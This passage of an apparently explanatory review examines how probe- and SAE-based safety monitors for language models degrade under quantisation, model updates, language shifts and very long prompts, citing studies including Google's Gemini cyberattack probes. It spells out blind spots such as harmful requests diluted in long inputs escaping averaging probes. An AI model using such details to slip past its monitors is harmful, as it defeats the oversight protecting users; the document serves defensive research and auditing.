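| 6 | 62.4% | 51.3% | 0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 27.7% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 12.4% | 54.7% |

At 6 bits, about half of Gemma's features fell below 0.9 but none fell below 0.5, so rounding degraded them more than it destroyed them. Running the original model twice gave 100% survival, which rules out errors in the procedure. The percentages depend on the cut-off. In Pythia at 6 bits, 80% of features survive with a cut-off of 0.8, and 44% with 0.95.

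Perplexity is the usual check on a quantised model, but Duan argues that it can miss damage to features. At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved by 5.6% while 18.7% of its features fell below the survival threshold. However, the full-precision Gemma had a perplexity of 459 in this test, compared with about 68 for Pythia, a model roughly 30 times smaller. Differences in tokenisers and passage length make the two figures hard to compare, but a gap this large suggests that something in the set-up made the text unusually hard for Gemma to predict. An improvement from such a high starting point is weak evidence about a model in normal use. The survival counts are more reliable because they do not depend on perplexity.

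Duan's results may also overstate the damage in deployment. Duan only simulated simple rounding, which raised Gemma's perplexity by 46% at 4 bits. The 4-bit methods in the study of probes choose their rounding more carefully. A probe also combines thousands of numbers, so rounding errors can partly cancel out, and its AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A feature, by contrast, counts as surviving only if it follows its old values closely on every token. As with the changes after fine-tuning, a lower correlation does not show that a feature's label has become wrong, and nobody graded the labels on the quantised models.

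### Can operators predict which monitors will fail?

It is fairly easy to predict which SAE features will survive quantisation. Four statistics from the full-precision model, including how often a feature fires and its peak value, predicted survival at 6 bits with an AUROC of 0.92 in Pythia and 0.97 in Gemma. Peak value was the best single predictor. In the quarter of Gemma's features with the lowest peaks, 5% survived, compared with 92% in the quarter with the highest. Rounding adds small errors everywhere, and these obscure a weak signal sooner than a strong one. Removing the models' smallest weights harmed mostly the same features, so the vulnerability seems to depend on the feature rather than the compression method.

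Predicting stale probes is harder. Duan trained statistical models to estimate the change in AUROC from facts available before anyone tests the updated model, such as the property, the layer, the kind of update and how well the probe separated the two groups originally. The comparison was with simple tables of average losses in similar cases. The figures are rank correlations between predicted and actual changes, where 1 means a perfect ordering:

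| Left out when fitting the prediction | Best table of averages | Best statistical model |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| One monitored property | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One language model | 0.64 | 0.67 |

An operator with time to recheck only 30% of the cells would find up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops by following the statistical model than by using a simpler ranking. The improvement was smallest for a language model left out of the fitting, which is the situation an operator with a new model would face. That result is also the least certain, because the study included only two language models.

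No one has shown that this kind of prediction works for thresholds, which can fail even when AUROC stays the same. General measures of similarity between two models' activations don't help much either. One such measure was at least 0.99 (1 means identical) between the base versions of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, yet the false-alarm rate roughly tripled.

Once the updated model is available, checking the monitor's false-alarm rate directly takes little effort. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the model and estimated the rate from the mean and spread of the new scores. In the first half of their study, which covered 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, this check caught 92% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved, compared with 2% for a rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria. It correctly passed 90% of the other cases.

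## Are labelled features a sturdier basis for monitors than trained probes?

In tests since early 2025, probes trained on labelled examples have usually done at least as well on unfamiliar text as monitors built on a few labelled SAE features. Researchers had hoped the features would do better, because a probe can pick up accidents of its training examples, such as punctuation. An SAE learns its features without those examples, so a monitor built on them seemed more likely to follow the concept itself.

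### Two tests of the hope

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on 113 classification tasks, mainly in Gemma 2 9B, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They trained ordinary probes on the model's full activations. For each SAE probe, they picked the features whose average values differed most between positive and negative training examples, then trained a linear classifier on those features alone. Adding SAE probes to the available methods did not improve average performance, even with little training data, unbalanced classes or wrong training labels.

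For eight tasks, the probes were also tested on text that differed from the training data. Three of these test sets were in another language, and others used altered names or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Ordinary probes generally did better than SAE probes on these tests too.

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a more detailed test on harmful requests. They expected harmful intent to be a simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, each with its own feature. A probe limited to a few features would then be unlikely to learn accidental patterns.

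The probes were trained on 4,046 prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and tested on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Many test prompts also came in wrappers that were not in the training data. Some wrappers disguised a harmful request, while others made it harmless, for example by asking the model only to repeat the text in capital letters.

The ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE feature could separate even the training examples well. A probe using about 20 features separated them and also did well on new prompts from the same sources, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the ordinary probe.

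Part of the problem is that the SAE discards information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations lost 0.002 on familiar prompts but 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so a test on familiar prompts alone would have missed almost all of the loss.

### How accidents get back in

A feature cannot have learned the quirks of a dataset that the SAE never saw, but choosing features with that dataset can still make a monitor rely on those quirks. In an early version of the DeepMind experiment, one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. An SAE has features for punctuation as well as for danger, and performance on the training examples doesn't show which of them will still work on other data.

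The researchers noticed the problem because they could see what the feature responded to. They corrected the formatting for all the probes, which may have helped the ordinary probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing, where a feature for punctuation reached an AUROC of 0.82 because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They could also find this flaw by running an ordinary probe over web text and reading the highest-scoring passages.

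Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objects that these experiments don't test the main advantage of labels, because limiting a probe to a few features doesn't use any human understanding of them. Marks thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to choose which to include. That would also be closer to how a team would build a monitor from labelled features.

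Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on three tasks where SAE probes transferred badly. They had one language model describe the eight most useful features and another rank them by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC on unfamiliar text by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another. For the third task, recognising politicians, they report a rise of 0.077 but conclude that all eight features are necessary, so the AUROC probably fell by that amount. The gains in the first two tasks were much smaller than the losses from the change of text.

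One of these tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". The model ranked a feature described as "mentions of living rooms" first, as a person probably would have. The feature's AUROC was 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French translations, and it never fired on the French for "living room". The description was accurate and relevant, but it did not indicate that the feature was specific to English.

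### Evidence in favour of features

Gallifant and colleagues, whose toxicity classifiers lost accuracy across languages, also reported that SAE features outperformed ordinary probes on safety tasks. But they summed the features over all tokens, while their ordinary probe used only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the choice of tokens affects this comparison. Against ordinary probes that used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of tasks when they also used only the last token, and on 19.6% when they used every token. The SAE probes' share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use every token and learn which ones to weight.

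A grammar dataset with many wrong labels provides a better example of a feature following the concept. The majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the dataset's labels. On the mislabelled sentences, a single feature for ungrammatical text was right considerably more often than a probe trained on the original labels. However, the two were about equally accurate overall, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

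Better SAE training has narrowed the gap between SAE probes and probes on raw activations. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, replaced 30% of the tokens in the training text with "...". This breaks up words that usually occur together, which reduces feature absorption. On the eight shifted tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, SAE probes improved by 1.5% in Pythia-160M and 2.4% in Gemma 2 2B, but probes on the raw activations were still better.

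SAEs may be most promising for monitoring when no examples of harm exist. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) grouped safe prompts by their SAE features and matched each new prompt to the nearest group. They then scored the prompt in one of two ways: by its distance from the group's centre, or by how badly a version of the SAE adapted to that group reconstructed the prompt's activation. In five models with at least 8 billion parameters, the better of the two methods had an AUROC of 0.904 to 0.937. That was 0.003 to 0.076 higher than Mahalanobis distance, a standard way to detect unusual data. A linear probe trained on unsafe examples still did better, at 0.972 to 0.993.

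These methods do not use labels, so their success does not show that labels are reliable. One version keeps only the features that fire most often on safe prompts, which would probably exclude a feature for harmful requests.

The position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that SAEs may be weaker for acting on known concepts but are especially useful for finding ones nobody thought to look for. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise notes that methods trained on labelled examples often detect known concepts better but cannot discover new ones. The evidence so far fits this view.

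### A failure that probes and features share

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) finds that both kinds of monitor, linear probes and SAEs, can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts when a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions.

Suppose an activation has two numbers and the model uses it for three concepts. Concept A adds (1, 0), B adds (0, 1) and C adds (0.71, 0.71). A monitor for C scores activations along C's direction:

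| Concepts in the text | Activation | Score for C |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.71 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.71 |
| C | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.00 |
| A and B together | (1, 1) | 1.42 |

A threshold of 0.85 works perfectly if each training text contains only one concept. But a text with both A and B triggers the monitor even though C is absent. This happens whether the direction came from a probe or an SAE's encoder.

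Monitors built on SAE features also react to irrelevant changes in a prompt. Mei and Ma trained linear safety classifiers on the features of Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, then varied the prompts in the same ways as in their tests of 27 SAEs. The AUROC stayed above 0.90 after every kind of change, but 4.2% to 9.5% of individual decisions flipped.

### Probes for Gemini

Trained probes also have problems when the text changes, as Google found. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The findings informed the monitors Google now uses in Gemini.

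They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that could exceed 900,000 tokens. They made the long prompts by placing a request before, after or between large collections of code.

| Probe | Short harmful prompts missed | Long harmful prompts missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
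| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax, 20 maxima added together | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Attention, maximum over 10-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The simplest probe averages its score over all n tokens:

score = (1/n) Σ w · xⱼ

Suppose a monitor averages the scores of all tokens in a prompt and raises an alarm if the average is above 0. Each token of a harmful request scores 5, and every other token scores −1. A prompt with 100 tokens of each kind averages 2, so the monitor raises an alarm. If the same request appears among 900,000 ordinary tokens, the average is about −0.999 and the monitor raises no alarm, because the harmful tokens score the same as before but hardly affect the average.

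An attention probe learns to give more weight to relevant tokens, but ordinary tokens can still outweigh them in a long prompt. If each harmful token gets 148 times the weight of an ordinary one, the 100 harmful tokens have 99% of the total weight in the short prompt but only 1.6% in the long one.

Taking the maximum over tokens avoids this dilution, since the highest score is 5 in both prompts. But a longer prompt also gives harmless tokens more chances to score high by accident. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, the chance of a false alarm is

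1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

The chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for 1,000 tokens and 59% for 900,000. This would explain why some of the probes that use a maximum flagged so many long harmless prompts.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests is a compromise. It takes a weighted average over each run of ten neighbouring tokens, then uses the highest of these averages:

score = maxₜ (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ), with j from t − 9 to t

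Here vⱼ is the score of token j and αⱼ is its learned weight. A short harmful passage can still trigger an alarm, but one odd token usually has less influence.

### Why the training data also had to vary

A maximum works well when the evidence of harm is in one place, but less well when a conversation becomes harmful over several turns and no single passage is enough to show it. The selected probe missed 26% of such conversations. The linear probe with a moving average missed only 5%, but it flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security.

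Kramár and colleagues conclude that a monitor needs both a suitable way of combining tokens and varied training data. Their clearest evidence about the data comes from the attention probe. Adding long prompts to its training cut its misses on such prompts from 87.9% to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive. Most of the other comparisons vary the probe's design instead of its data, so they provide less evidence about how much variety is necessary. The usual training set had 3,175 examples, of which only 41 were harmful conversations with several turns.

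To handle uncertain cases, the researchers combined the probe with a language model, using two thresholds:

- Below the lower threshold, the system treats the prompt as harmless.
- Above the upper threshold, it treats the prompt as harmful.
- Between them, it asks Gemini 2.5 Flash to decide.

Sending about 8% of prompts to the language model gave a lower error than either method alone. A cheaper setting still had a lower error than the language model alone, at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. The error bars were wide, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving.

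This arrangement helps only when the probe is uncertain. The averaging probe in the example gives the long harmful prompt nearly the same score as ordinary code, so the prompt would never reach the language model. The problem is worse for a labelled feature, because its value is exactly zero whether it missed its threshold narrowly or by a wide margin. An operator could identify near misses from the value before the threshold is applied, but none of these studies tested that.

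### What to check before and after deployment

A team that wants to use labelled features needs a separate check for each way a label can fail. Some remedies have worked in experiments, but mostly for trained probes.

| Failure | Test | Remedy | Evidence for the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direction moves after a change to the model's weights | Measure catch and false-alarm rates again after every change | Retrain the probe, or map new activations back to the old ones | Duan tested both on probes; nobody has tested them on labelled features |
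| The feature stays silent in another language | Run the same requests in every language | Train on that language, or add features that fire in it | Gallifant and colleagues tested training; adding features is only a proposal |
| The scores shift | Run stored prompts at the current threshold | Set a new threshold | Shire and Kim corrected false-alarm rates, but not poor detection |
| The label was too broad from the start | Compare harmful requests with similar harmless ones | Train on such pairs, or relabel the feature on current traffic | Schwarz tested training on pairs; relabelling is only a proposal |
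| The effect on behaviour changes | Amplify or remove the feature before and after an update | Choose another feature | Only a proposal |
| A long input hides a harmful passage | Insert known harmful requests into long documents | Take the maximum over short windows, or train on long inputs | Kramár and colleagues tested both on probes |

Native speakers should check the translated pairs, because a bad translation can make it look as if a feature doesn't activate in that language. The team should also test in long conversations, since a direction that works at the start can rank answers in the reverse order later.

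*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) offers a way to produce hard negatives in large numbers. Wu and Wei had a language model rewrite harmful requests and give each one a harmless twin with as many of the same words as possible. One request asks for a printer that can produce passable twenty-pound notes, and its twin asks about stage money. They also tracked words that appeared too often in either the harmful or the harmless requests, so that a probe could not rely on them.

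### How many examples does a check need?

A team can use a labelled feature as a monitor without training examples, but it still needs examples to test the monitor. Catching all of 59 independent harmful requests supports a miss rate of at most 5%, by the same calculation as Gao's for false alarms. The team needs a separate test set for each language and type of input. If the monitor misses even one request in a set, the team needs a larger set to support the same claim.

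Retraining a probe takes many more. Wu and Wei measured probe error, defined as 1 − AUROC, in 20 models with up to a million training examples. For one type of probe and a test of factual truth in the Qwen2.5 models, the error was roughly

E = E_min + (0.5 − E_min) × 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N)

D is the number of examples, N is the model's size in billions of parameters, and E_min is the lowest error the probe can reach in that model. For a 7-billion-parameter model, about 1,300 examples close half the gap between the error from guessing and E_min, and about 11,600 close 90%. The constants differ between tasks and model families, so these figures are only rough guides.

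Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes had no advantage on average at any training-set size they tested, from 2 to 1,024 examples. This weakens the case for preferring labelled features when examples are scarce.

### What relabelling can and cannot repair

Relabelling on current traffic means repeating the labelling procedure with texts that activate the feature now. This would correct a label that no longer describes what the feature responds to. Harmful requests that don't activate the feature never enter the sample, so the team still needs separate tests to find them.

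Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use the model's weights instead of a sample of texts to predict which output words a feature should promote. They test the prediction by removing the feature while the model reads the text that activates it most, and checking whether the preference for the top word changes. Across 16 tests, removing a feature with a clear set of related words had a larger effect than removing a comparable feature without one in 88% to 100% of pairs. But only about a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 had such a set. Repeating the check after an update might show that a feature's effect had changed, but not whether the feature still fires on the right requests.

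A team that retrains an SAE should relabel all its features. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) trained an existing SAE further on a mixture of safety data and general text. Afterwards, the features' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.73 to their original ones, and the paper warns that a feature with the same number may no longer have the same meaning.

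### Why these failures go unnoticed

If a feature fails to activate on a harmful request, the monitor raises no alarm, just as it should for a harmless one. Operators can find false alarms by reviewing the alarms they receive, but that review won't show them the harmful requests the monitor missed.

The number of alarms doesn't help much either, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a monitor receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest. An unnoticed failure then reduces its catch rate from 90% to 10%:

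| | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Total alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| After the failure | 10 | 9,999 | 10,009 |

The total falls by less than 1%. The number of false alarms would typically vary by about 100 by chance from one batch of a million requests to the next, so nobody would notice a drop of 80.

A summary score can also hide a failure. The attention probe that missed 87.9% of long harmful prompts raised no false alarms on long harmless ones, and its overall error of 3.53% was slightly lower than the 3.71% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller language model. The overall score weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed harmful requests. That weighting is reasonable for a service with mostly harmless users, but it means a team has to look at each type of input separately.

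Reviewing a random sample of the requests that raised no alarm is slow. In the example, about 990,000 requests raise no alarm and the failed monitor should have caught 90 of them, so reviewers would have to read about 11,000 to find one miss. Choosing the riskiest requests could make this faster. Mei and Ma ranked altered prompts by how likely their classifiers were to get them wrong, and the top 20% contained 89% of the errors for Gemma and 93% for Llama. But their ranking used the correct answers, which an operator doesn't have for live traffic.

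A more practical option is to run known harmful requests through the deployed monitor regularly, in every language and at every length it has to handle, and compare the catch rate with the rate at release. Shire and Kim's check does this for false alarms, using stored harmless prompts. Extending it to harmful prompts would reveal features that fail to fire, but only on the kinds of request the team included.
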